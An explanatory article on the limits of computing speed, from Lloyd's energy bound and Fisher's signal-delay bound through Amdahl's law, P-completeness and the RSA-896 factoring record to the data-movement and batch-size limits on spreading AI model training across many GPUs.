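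Completing a step within one cycle at 5 GHz requires only 8.3 × 10^−25 joules, about 3,500 times less than Landauer's minimum at room temperature. The computer can in principle reuse this energy for the next step instead of dissipating it. If a gate put the 10^−16 joules of an energy-efficient modern switch into a single quantum step, the bound would allow 6 × 10^17 steps per second, about a hundred million times the clock rate of the fastest commercial processors. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers already reach the bound if E counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates. That energy is very small, so the gates are slow.

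### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) uses the bound to calculate the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, its energy E would be mc², or 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and it could perform 2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The graphics processor in an M6 laptop performs at most about 5 × 10^12 operations per second.

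The memory of Lloyd's machine would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and the machine would have to get rid of its errors as heat. Lloyd estimated that its surface could radiate about 7 × 10^40 erroneous bits per second, so no more than about one operation in ten billion could go wrong. Even at that error rate, the machine would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, through the surface of a one-litre box. Lloyd concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

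He also estimated the speed of a kilogram of ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If most of the nuclei stored one bit each, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allowed 10^15 operations per bit per second, the total would be about 10^40 operations per second. That is still 2 × 10^27 times the speed of the M6. Such a memory would be hard to use, because reading even 10^23 bits one after another at a trillion per second would take more than 3,000 years.

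Lloyd's limit on total operations per second does not depend on how many gates share the energy. If N gates share it equally, each has energy E/N and performs 2E/(πħN) operations per second, so together they perform 2E/πħ. A designer could put all the energy into one gate that takes a thousand steps in a given time, or divide it among a thousand gates that take one step each. Both designs perform the same number of operations, but the single gate would finish a chain of a thousand dependent steps a thousand times sooner. Parallel machines have the advantage in practice because fast operation produces more heat.

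Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, objects that energy alone does not limit computing speed. He designed a quantum system that carries out a calculation of any length while passing through only about three fully distinguishable states. The system is spread over many stages of the calculation at once and moves through them gradually, so each state overlaps heavily with the one before. It therefore needs far less energy than Lloyd's formula requires, but its internal clock needs at least one quantum bit per step. Jordan concludes that a true speed limit also requires limits on how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals can travel. The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) accepts this point. Lloyd fixed his laptop's volume but calculated the figure of 5.4 × 10^50 from its energy alone, so the Margolus–Levitin theorem does not by itself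 establish that figure as a maximum.

### How far a signal travels in one cycle

At 5 GHz a clock cycle lasts 200 picoseconds, and light in a vacuum travels 6 centimetres in that time (3 × 10^8 metres per second × 2 × 10^−10 seconds). For a signal to reach another component and return within one cycle, the component can be at most 3 centimetres away, even if it responds instantly. A square chip with the H100's area of 814 square millimetres would be 2.9 centimetres across, and light would take almost a whole cycle to cross it and return. Signals in wires are slower. A message to a machine ten metres away takes at least 167 cycles to arrive.

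Serial computation runs faster on a compact machine, because each step may have to wait for a result to travel from the other side. Parallel computation is slowed less by these delays if each processor can do a lot of work between messages.

Lloyd measures this by dividing the time a signal takes to cross a computer by the time a bit takes to flip. The ratio is about ten billion for his one-litre laptop, because light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross it and each bit could flip every 4 × 10^−20 seconds. Most of its operations would have to proceed without information from the far side. Compressing the machine at the same energy shortens the distances but leaves less room for memory. In the extreme case, a kilogram compressed into a black hole would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, but on only 4 × 10^16 bits, and a signal could travel around it in less time than a bit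 took to flip. Lloyd treats this as entirely serial computation. Nobody knows whether a black hole could compute, and this one would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds.

### Fisher's bound on parallel speed

In 1988 the mathematician David Fisher used signal delays to limit the speed of any parallel computer in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*. Imagine processors spread evenly through space, and let one step be the time a signal takes to reach a neighbouring processor. An answer that is ready after t steps can depend only on processors within a distance of about t. In d dimensions there are about t^d of these, and each has taken at most t steps, so at most about t^(d+1) steps can have contributed to the answer. A computation with T steps in total therefore takes a time of at least about

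t = T^(1/(d+1))

This bound is the cube root of T for a flat machine and the fourth root for a solid one, where T is the number of steps one processor would need to do the work alone. (One sentence in Markov's review gives a different root, but the review's table and worked examples agree with these.) The bound describes the best possible case, but if every step depends on the previous one, the computation still takes T steps on any machine.

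Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 tables of numbers in the standard way takes about 10^12 multiplications. If every processor could reach every other one without delay, as theorists often assume, a trillion processors could finish in about 15 steps, one to multiply and 14 to add up the results in pairs. Fisher's bound implies that a flat machine needs at least about 10,000 steps and a three-dimensional one about 1,000, however many processors it has.

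Heat reduces the solid machine's advantage. If a large machine can sustain only as many operations per step as its surface can cool, Earley's scaling rules replace the t³ active processors with t² for ordinary hardware or t^2.5 for reversible hardware. The following figures combine those rules with Fisher's argument and leave out constant factors.

| Machine | Most steps in time t | Least time for 10^12 steps |
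|---|---|---|
| Flat | t³ | 10,000 |
| Solid, ordinary, cooled through its surface | t³ | 10,000 |
| Solid, reversible, cooled through its surface | t^3.5 | About 2,700 |
| Solid, no heat limit | t⁴ | 1,000 |

Building upwards therefore brings an ordinary computer no lasting gain in this respect once heat limits it, although shorter wires can still help at smaller sizes. Markov adds that stacking two or three layers of circuits does not change the exponent, because the fourth root applies only if the number of layers keeps growing.

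Data also take up space, so by the same reasoning a machine in d dimensions needs at least about I^(1/d) steps to bring together I inputs. For 10^12 inputs in three dimensions, that is 10,000 steps. Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, propose a stricter bound of I^(1/(d−1)), or a million steps in the same example, for computations that need all their input at once, reasoning that information can enter a region only through its surface. But a machine can load its data gradually and store them throughout its volume, so Fisher's bound of I^(1/d) seems safer for most work.

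### Loose and tight limits

Markov calls a limit loose when real machines are nowhere near it, and he counts the limits on energy and speed as loose. He notes that Lloyd's calculation would let Moore's law continue for 150 years and a similar one for 600, while the semiconductor industry in 2014 expected only 10 to 20 more years. Engineers have also found ways around limits that looked firm. Manufacturers used lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to make the 14-nanometre generation of chips, although the usual rule for focusing light seemed to prevent those lasers from making even 65-nanometre features. They did this partly by altering the patterns they projected to compensate for the blur.

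Markov considers Fisher's bound reasonably tight because communication already limits many parallel programs, with exceptions such as multimedia processing and web search. This evidence is indirect, since he doesn't compare the bound with measured running times. The bound also leaves out constant factors, so it can't show how close any particular machine is to the limit. But the distance a signal travels in one cycle is already close to the size of a chip, while an H100 operation uses hundreds of millions of times the energy needed to erase a bit. Markov sees more room for improvement in saving energy than in overcoming distance. To address distance, he suggests placing gates better, stacking them in three dimensions and choosing algorithms that communicate less.

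## How far many processors can replace one faster processor

Since heat halted the rise in clock rates, most new computing power has come from adding processors. How useful they are depends on how much of a job people can divide among them.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers at IBM, argued in 1967 that the indivisible parts of a program would soon dominate its running time. Suppose a job takes one hour on one processor, and a share s of that hour goes on serial steps. With N processors the serial part still takes s hours, while the rest shrinks to (1 − s)/N hours. The gain is therefore

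speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If s is 5 per cent, the job has 3 minutes of serial work and 57 minutes of work that divides perfectly among processors. Ten processors finish it in 8.7 minutes and a hundred in about 3.6. A million processors cut the 57 minutes to about three thousandths of a second, but the job still takes 3 minutes, so the speedup is just under 20. One processor 20 times as fast would do equally well. Adding another million processors would save less than two thousandths of a second, while doubling the speed of the processor that does the serial work would save a minute and a half.

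### Gustafson's answer

In 1988 John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories replied that people with bigger machines seldom run the same job on them. They keep the running time fixed and use the extra processors for a finer grid or more data. Suppose a job takes N processors one hour, of which a share s is serial. One processor would need s hours for the serial part and (1 − s)N hours for everything the others did, so

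scaled speedup = s + (1 − s)N

| Processors | Amdahl, s = 5% | Gustafson, s = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.55 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 950,000 |

The two formulas agree once s means the same thing in both. Amdahl's 5 per cent is a share of the time on one processor, while Gustafson's is a share of the time on the parallel machine. Gustafson's job for a hundred processors would take one processor 95 hours, and the 3-minute serial part is only 0.05 per cent of that. With that value of s, Amdahl's formula also gives a speedup of 95.

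An engineer can use Amdahl's law to calculate how much sooner a given job will finish on more processors, which matters to someone waiting for one answer. Gustafson's law instead gives how much more work a laboratory can do in the time it already has.

Gustafson, Gary Montry and Robert Benner measured both on a machine with 1,024 processors. On three scientific problems of fixed size, the machine was 502 to 637 times as fast as one of its processors. When they let the problems grow with the machine, it was 1,009 to 1,020 times as fast. In Amdahl's formula, a speedup of 502, about half the ideal 1,024, corresponds to a serial share of only 0.1 per cent.

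Gustafson's formula assumes that the serial part stays the same size as the problem grows, which isn't always true. When forecasters halve a weather model's grid spacing, the model has eight times as many cells and needs twice as many time steps. Eight times as many processors can share the cells, but the steps still have to run one after another, so the forecast takes twice as long.

### Work and the longest chain

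Computer scientists usually describe a computation by two numbers, because few programs consist of one wholly serial part and one perfectly divisible part. The work, W, is the total number of steps. The longest chain, D, is the number of steps in the longest sequence where each step needs the previous one's result. N processors need at least W/N steps of time, and at least D.

Richard Brent showed in 1974 that a good schedule comes close to these minimums. Put every step that needs no earlier result on level one, every step that needs only level-one results on level two, and so on up to level D. If a level has w steps, N processors can finish it in at most 1 + (w − 1)/N units of time, allowing for a last round in which some of them have nothing to do. Adding up the D levels gives Brent's bound:

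time ≤ D + (W − D)/N

Dividing by W turns the right-hand side into the denominator of Amdahl's formula, with s = D/W. A computation whose longest chain is 5 per cent of its work will therefore speed up by at least 6.9 times on ten processors, and could speed up more if other work can run at the same time as the chain. The speedup can never exceed W/D, which is 20 here. These bounds ignore the time needed to move data.

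Adding a list of numbers can be divided well among processors. One processor adding 1,024 numbers makes 1,023 additions, each using the total so far. Because the order of the additions doesn't matter, 512 processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add the 512 results in pairs, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds. The work is still 1,023 steps, but the longest chain of additions that depend on each other is 10, so the greatest possible speedup is about 102. With 16 processors, the sum takes at least 64 steps, Brent's upper bound is 73, and adding in pairs takes 67.

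The ratio of chain to work also falls as the list grows. It is about 1 per cent for 1,024 numbers, but for a billion numbers the chain has 30 steps and the ratio is about three in a hundred million. A measured serial share may therefore be a poor guide to a larger version of the same problem.

### A chain that nobody knows how to shorten

In 1999, Ron Rivest of MIT built a puzzle that he hoped nobody could solve faster by adding processors. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a fixed 2,048-bit number and keeps the remainder, then repeats the process with that remainder, for a total of 79,685,186,856,218 squarings. Each squaring needs the previous remainder. Rivest chose the number of squarings to take about 35 years, allowing for expected improvements in processors. People call this a time-lock puzzle because the answer unlocks a hidden message after a roughly predictable delay.

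Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after about three and a half years of squaring on one core of a desktop computer, at roughly 720,000 squarings per second. A second team, led by Simon Peffers, solved it within weeks of Fabrot after only about two months of computation, using a chip configured for this one task that did squarings about 20 times as fast. The team could not do two squarings at once, but one squaring of a 2,048-bit number involves hundreds of smaller multiplications, and the chip did many of them at the same time. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up a chain of dependent steps by shortening each step, but only until the step has no more independent parts.

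Rivest could skip the squarings because he knew the two prime factors of n, which let him first reduce the enormous exponent and then get the answer in about two thousand multiplications. The calculation is called serial because decades of effort have turned up no shortcut for someone without the factors, but nobody has proved that none exists.

### NC and P-complete problems

Theorists count a problem as highly parallel if it can be solved in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the input, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Stephen Cook named this class NC, for "Nick's class", after Nicholas Pippenger. Sorting, multiplying matrices and finding shortest routes are in NC.

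Every problem in NC is also in P, the class that one processor can solve in polynomial time, because one processor can do the others' work in turn. No one knows whether everything in P is also in NC. Theorists call the problems in P that seem hardest to divide "P-complete", and if any one of these is in NC, then all of P is. The standard example is working out the output of a logic circuit from its inputs. The obvious method follows the signals from gate to gate, and the longest path may pass through almost every gate. Most theorists expect that no method is drastically faster.

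P versus NC appears to remain open as of December 2026. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not bear on it, because that hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, which most theorists think lies outside P. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) mentions another proof by a research version of Claude, which Anthropic reported in November. That proof concerns VP, an algebraic counterpart of P made up of polynomials that are easy to calculate. Leslie Valiant and colleagues showed in 1983 that the work of calculating any polynomial in VP can be split efficiently among many processors, but their argument does not carry over to ordinary programs.

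These classes are a rough guide in practice, and a small change to a problem can move it from one class to the other. Suppose a host wants to invite guests, no two of whom quarrel, until nobody else can be added. If the host must go down a list in order and invite everyone who fits, finding the resulting group is P-complete. But if any such group will do, a method that Michael Luby published in 1986 finds one in a few parallel rounds, using random choices.

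A problem can also be in NC and still gain little from parallel processing in practice. One processor needs about ten million steps to find which of a million web pages, joined by ten million links, a reader can reach from a given page. The textbook parallel method squares a million-by-million table about 20 times, which takes around 2 × 10^19 steps by ordinary matrix multiplication, so it would need two trillion processors to match one processor's time. Conversely, a P-complete problem with 10^12 steps could keep a million processors busy if its longest chain of dependent steps were a million steps long. The definition of NC also ignores communication delays, which Fisher's bound shows cannot be neglected in a large enough machine.

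### What the formulas leave out

Processors that share a job have to exchange data, which takes much longer than an addition. McKenney's *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives timings for a server with four 1.8 GHz processors. Acquiring a lock, which stops other processors from changing a piece of shared data, took about 110 clock cycles even when no other processor was trying to acquire it. Updating a value that another processor held took about 510.

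At 500 cycles per exchange, the ten rounds needed to add 1,024 numbers in pairs would take about 5,000 cycles, while one processor could finish alone in about 1,000. Splitting the work would therefore make it about five times slower, instead of the theoretical 102 times faster. With a billion numbers, each processor can add up millions of its own before it exchanges anything, so the exchanges add little to the total time.

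Simulations on a grid behave similarly. A processor that handles a cube of 100 × 100 × 100 cells has a million cells to update and must send the values of about 60,000 cells on the faces to neighbouring processors. If the same grid is spread over a thousand times as many processors, each handles a cube of 10 × 10 × 10, with 1,000 cells to update and about 600 values to send. Each processor then sends ten times as many values per cell it updates. This is one reason why enlarging the problem along with the machine works much better than dividing a fixed problem among more processors.

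Extra processors can even make a job slower. Suppose each one adds a ten-thousandth of the single-processor time, as might happen if a coordinator had to deal with them one by one. Running time, as a fraction of the time on one processor, becomes

s + (1 − s)/N + 0.0001N

With s at 5 per cent, the speedup peaks at about 14 with roughly a hundred processors. It falls to 6.6 at a thousand, and beyond about 9,500 the job takes longer than on one processor. If messages spread along a branching tree instead, the last term grows with log N, and a million processors can still reach a speedup of about 19.

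Processors also lose time waiting for one another. Many programs require every processor to finish one step before any starts the next, so each step takes as long as the slowest processor needs. If each processor has a 1 per cent chance of taking twice as long on a given step, about one step in ten is delayed with ten processors. With a thousand, practically every step is delayed, and the program runs at about half speed even though 99 per cent of the processors are on time.

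### Measured speedups

Silas Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues at MIT tested seven widely used programs on a 48-core computer in 2010. Compiling the Linux operating system was 35 times as fast on 48 cores as on one. The speedup fell short of 48 mostly because of serial stages at the start and a few slow jobs at the end. Other programs sped up less because the cores competed for data inside the operating system. A mail server's throughput collapsed as the number of cores approached 48, largely because of a single lock on a table that each core needed for only a moment. About 3,000 lines of changes to Linux removed most of these bottlenecks, so the poor results were due more to the software than to any limit on the tasks.

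A high speedup can also be misleading, because the program may have been slow to begin with. In 2015 Frank McSherry, Michael Isard and Derek Murray compared published results for several systems that analyse networks on clusters of machines. Four of these systems took between 249 and 857 seconds on 128 cores to rank the accounts in a Twitter network with about 1.5 billion links. The researchers' own simple program took 300 seconds on one core of a laptop, and 110 seconds after they reordered the data to suit the laptop's memory. The clusters did get faster as machines were added, but much of the extra hardware was used for overhead that the single-core program avoided.

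In a similarly misleading case McKenney describes, two threads searching a maze from opposite ends often finished more than twice as fast as one thread searching from the start. The speedup beyond twofold came from the better search method. A single thread that alternated between the two ends gained much of the benefit without a second processor.

On supercomputers, the gap between peak and achieved speed depends heavily on the test. The usual ranking uses Linpack, which solves a large set of equations whose coefficients are nearly all non-zero. A run on one of the largest machines does more than ten million operations per coefficient, so the processors can compute for a long time between fetches of data. A second test, HPCG, solves equations whose coefficients are nearly all zero, as in many physical simulations. It does only two operations with each stored coefficient before fetching the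 next, and the processors must regularly combine their results.

| Machine, 2025 | Peak, petaflops | Linpack | HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 2,746 | 1,742 (63%) | 17.4 (0.6%) |
| Fugaku, Japan | 537 | 442 (82%) | 16.0 (3.0%) |

A petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second. El Capitan has five times Fugaku's peak speed but is only 9 per cent faster on HPCG. Most of the speed is lost inside each machine's nodes, where memory can't supply numbers as fast as the chips could use them, and messages between nodes add to the loss. The share of peak speed that a supercomputer can use depends on the program. A program that resembles Linpack can use most of it, while one that resembles HPCG can use about a hundredth.

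### Factoring RSA-896

Two factoring records from September 2026 show both kinds of work within a single job. RSA-896 is an 896-bit product of two primes, from a list that the company RSA once published as a challenge to codebreakers. Many encryption systems rely on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored it using Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs), and published the factors on 19 September in *RSA-896*. It was the second record in 16 days, as *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) points out.

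According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Claude helped move an existing open-source program, CADO-NFS, onto GPUs. The computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, with up to 2,048 GPUs running at once. That is an average of about 1,100 GPUs, just over half the peak. If all 2,048 had been busy throughout, the job would have taken about five and a half days. The gap could be due to changes in how many machines were available or to stages that can use fewer of them, but the totals are not detailed enough to separate these causes.

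The program uses the number field sieve, the fastest known method for ordinary computers on numbers of this size. It looks for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target, because such a pair usually reveals a factor. To find one, it first collects billions of "relations", each of which records how certain numbers break down into small primes. This search is called sieving. Each machine can search its own range of candidates and report what it finds, so the machines need almost no contact with each other. If one drops out, only its own range is lost.

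The program must then choose a set of relations in which every prime appears an even number of times, so that their product is a square. To do this, it solves a huge set of equations that track only whether each count is odd or even. CADO-NFS uses the block Wiedemann algorithm, which multiplies a vector by an enormous table millions of times. Each multiplication requires the whole result of the previous one, so the processors that share the table must exchange their parts of the vector every time.

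The clearest breakdown by stage comes from RSA-260, the 862-bit number that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored on 3 September with the same software, also adapted to GPUs by AI agents. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* gives these figures:

| Stage | GPU-days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the polynomials that define the search | 643 | 13% |
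| Sieving | 3,813 | 77% |
| Linear algebra | 467 | 9% |

The whole job took about two weeks. Its table had 656 million rows and 98.4 billion non-zero entries. The linear algebra took a similar share of the work in 2020, when factoring RSA-250 needed 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the table, according to Schneier's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020).

A tenth of the work can take most of the time if it can't run on as many processors as the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the linear algebra for RSA-260 ran efficiently on at most 64 GPUs. It would take 7.3 days. The other stages would take 2.2 days on 2,048 GPUs and about five hours on 20,000, but the whole job would still take more than a week.

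Researchers have found several ways to loosen this limit. Block Wiedemann splits the long sequence of multiplications into a few shorter ones that can run in separate places, although a step in the middle must combine their results. *Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus* describes how this let a team solve the table for a 768-bit number in under four months on clusters in three countries. The team also sieved for longer than it had to, because surplus relations allow a smaller table, so the extra parallel work shortened the serial stage. Fast connections still matter within each cluster, and Jeljeli (2014) worked out how to run a closely related calculation on GPUs joined by InfiniBand, a high-speed network for data centres. For smaller numbers, it can be best to avoid the network. When *cuda-mpqs*, a program that uses an older sieve, factored the 512-bit RSA-155 in July 2026, 64 GPUs shared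 the sieving and a single one did the linear algebra.

Although the work divides well among processors, the returns are not proportional. By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, each doubling of computation adds only about 25 bits to the length of number that can be factored at this size. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much computation as RSA-896, or some 900 GPU-years, which 2,048 GPUs could supply in little more than five months if the linear algebra kept pace. A 2,048-bit number, the size many systems use today, would take roughly 35 billion times as much as RSA-896. Weis stressed that his run involved no significant advance in the algorithm and did not threaten keys of that size. Rumours spread in late November that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048, but Rzeczpospolita found no confirmation, and more GPUs alone could not explain such a result. Rivest's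 puzzle also uses a 2,048-bit number, so for now nobody can skip its chain of squarings by factoring the number in parallel.

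## How far the training of one AI model can be spread over many chips

Training a language model, like factoring RSA-896, combines work that machines can share easily with steps that must be done in order. Thousands of chips can contribute to a single update of the model's parameters, but each update has to start from the result of the previous one.

### The serial chain in training

An update starts with a batch of text, often several million tokens. The batch passes through the model's layers in order, and each layer multiplies its inputs by large tables of parameters. A second pass runs backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The training program then adjusts all the parameters and moves on to the next batch.

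Almost all of this arithmetic can run in parallel. The training text already exists, so the model can predict every token in a batch at the same time. But each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and each batch needs the parameters as adjusted after the previous batch.

This chain is short compared with the total work. With batches of 4 million tokens, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens make 75,000 updates. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and if each needs two multiplications of tables in each direction, one update takes 384 multiplications in a row and the whole training run takes about 29 million. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, the whole sequence would take a little over four minutes. A single H100 running at its peak speed would need about ten years for the same training. Unlimited chips with unlimited bandwidth could speed up the work about a millionfold, but real chips have to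 exchange a lot of data over limited bandwidth.

### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers divide training among GPUs in four main ways, which differ mostly in how often the GPUs have to communicate.

| Method | What it divides | What the GPUs exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Gradients for the parameters | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | The sequence of layers | The output of one group of layers | Whenever part of the batch moves to the next group |
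| Tensor parallelism | The table of parameters in each layer | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Alternative blocks within a layer | Intermediate values for each token | In every layer that has such blocks |

In data parallelism, several copies of the model process different parts of the batch and combine their gradients before the update.

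Pipeline parallelism works like the pipeline inside a processor. If the whole batch moved through eight stages in one piece, each stage would be idle seven eighths of the time, so engineers cut the batch into smaller pieces. With p stages and m pieces, the simplest schedule leaves each stage idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, or 18 per cent with eight stages and 32 pieces. Newer schedules fill nearly all of the gaps with calculations that no other stage depends on.

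Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of a layer's blocks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, and a small routing calculation determines where to send each token.

Each of these methods needs more communication as it divides the work into more parts. Large training runs combine the methods because the number of GPUs is then the product of the numbers of parts, so each method can divide the work into fewer parts. Falcon-180B, a model from 2023, used 64-way data parallelism, eight pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism, on 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs.

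*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Meta kept tensor and expert parallelism within one zone of a building, used pipeline parallelism between zones, and used data parallelism between buildings, where delays were longest.

### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a training run could get before the steps that must run one after another took up all the available time. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version of the argument.

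Suppose a model has N parameters and its developers train it on 20N tokens, the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended. With a batch of B tokens, training takes 20N/B updates. If it has to finish in time t_train, each update can take at most

t_train × B / 20N

Each layer needs two multiplications forwards and two backwards. If each multiplication, with the communication that follows, takes at least t_latency, one update takes at least 4 × layers × t_latency. This must fit into the time available, so

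N ≤ t_train × B / (80 × layers × t_latency)

Epoch AI uses three months (about 7.9 million seconds), a batch of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and 9 microseconds. The right-hand side is then 3.15 × 10^13 / 0.0864, or about 365 trillion parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion. Training compute is 6ND, or 120N² here, so the largest possible run takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. It would consist of 1.8 billion updates of 4.3 milliseconds each.

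This limit is an application of Amdahl's law, and adding GPUs does not raise it. Compute depends on N², so doubling the batch size or the training time raises the limit fourfold, as does halving the number of layers or the latency.

The figure of 9 microseconds is plausible but uncertain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, the H100's predecessor, and they allowed about the same for the network. They expect their estimates to be right only to within a factor of ten or a hundred. In current training, one multiplication on one GPU typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds, so latency hardly matters yet.

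### The earlier loss of efficiency

Moving data makes a larger run inefficient long before latency makes it impossible. An H100 can do about 299 multiply-and-add operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two n-by-n tables takes n³ of these operations and moves 3n² numbers, so the memory keeps up only if n is at least about 900. Dividing a job among more GPUs leaves each with smaller tables, and eventually the GPUs spend more time waiting for data than calculating. The network between GPUs causes a similar problem.

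Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated these effects for three-month runs and searched for the best way to divide the work. With H100s, runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP fell below 80 per cent of the efficiency a single GPU can sustain. This threshold is a thousandth of the compute at the latency wall. The older A100 had a higher threshold, 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100 improved on its arithmetic speed more than on its connections.

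Beyond this point, more GPUs still help. The simplified theory suggests that ten times as many would bring about five times the speed, so a developer with enough money could continue until the latency wall, where adding GPUs would bring no gain. Money could well run out first, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the rental prices of September 2024.

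### Critical batch size

Larger batches would ease both limits, because they reduce the number of updates that must be done in sequence and give every GPU more work between exchanges. But they help only up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate that, like an opinion poll, becomes more accurate with a larger sample. Once it is accurate enough, adding text to the batch barely changes the update.

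Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a formula for this in 2018:

improvement per update = greatest possible improvement / (1 + B_crit/B)

At the critical batch size, B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of text. Making the batch ten times larger cuts the number of updates by only 45 per cent but requires 5.5 times as much text.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, because finding the remaining errors takes a larger sample. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed it was inversely proportional to the reducible loss, which makes it grow as compute^(1/6). Doubling the batch then requires 64 times the compute. They expected the number of layers to grow almost as fast, so the two would roughly cancel out in the formula for the latency wall. They based this on the shapes of the models Hoffmann's team trained, though nobody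 had tested whether those shapes were the best. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise both limits.

The efficiency limit depends heavily on these assumptions:

| Assumption, for three-month runs on H100s | Efficient up to |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| All latencies ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 FLOP |
| The fastest links between all GPUs, not just groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
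| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10^31 FLOP |
| Batch grows as (training tokens)^0.47 | 3 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Batch grows as compute^0.33 | 3 × 10^33 FLOP |

The exponent of 0.47 comes from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024). Experiments in that paper showed that the critical batch size rose with the amount of training text and hardly changed when only the model grew. The exponent of 0.33 comes from DeepSeek, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered it rather optimistic.

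Later measurements favour the 0.47 law over the baseline. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this size at different points in training and used the results to start with small batches and enlarge them later. Their billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43 per cent fewer updates.

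A newer optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes, may allow even larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) trained models on 10.4 billion tokens with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The best loss varied by no more than 0.004 across these batch sizes. Under the 0.47 law, the critical size for that much text is about 0.9 million tokens, so even a batch about twice the critical size raised the loss very little. However, the two studies defined the critical size differently, and the model tested here was small.

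All these results come from runs far smaller than the ones they are supposed to predict. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that research on the best batch size is scarce because the experiments are expensive. Theory offers little help, because a recent mathematical model of the critical batch size covers only a very restricted kind of problem, as *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) points out.

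Developers have nevertheless moved well past batches of 4 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used batches of up to 63 million. In the latency wall formula, a batch 16 times as large raises the compute limit about 250-fold. But developers now train on more text per parameter, which requires more updates in sequence. At 500 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the limit would be 25 times lower, so the net gain would be about tenfold.

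### How close current training runs are

No known training run has reached either limit. The largest that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 (2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is one fortieth of the original efficiency limit and one forty-thousandth of the latency wall. Undisclosed runs may be larger.

The size of data centres gives a rough upper bound. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the site could supply about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in three months. Lee expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be able to do over 225 of these runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in three months. A single site would then come close to the original limit at about the time Erdil and Schneider-Joseph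 predicted.

By then the limit will probably be higher. Nvidia's GB200 system, which reached data centres in 2025, connects 72 GPUs in a rack through NVLink, the company's fastest link, compared with eight in an H100 server. Microsoft used 8,192 of the newer GPUs in one training benchmark. NVLink carries 1,800 gigabytes per second for each GPU, twice the H100's rate. Outside the rack, each GPU has the same 400-gigabit connection as an H100, although it does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Putting the rack's figures into Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for bandwidth, with their other assumptions unchanged, gives an efficiency limit of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times the H100's limit. Larger batches would raise it further.

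Epoch AI found that latency improved more slowly than any other measure of hardware performance between 2017 and 2024. Instead of reducing latency, developers can train models for longer, which Epoch AI judges makes economic sense up to about nine months. The original calculation assumed three months of training, and tripling that raises the latency wall ninefold.

Developers have also chosen not to make single training runs as large as they could. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the main laboratories spent much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 used more data in its initial training than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals.

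### Training across several sites

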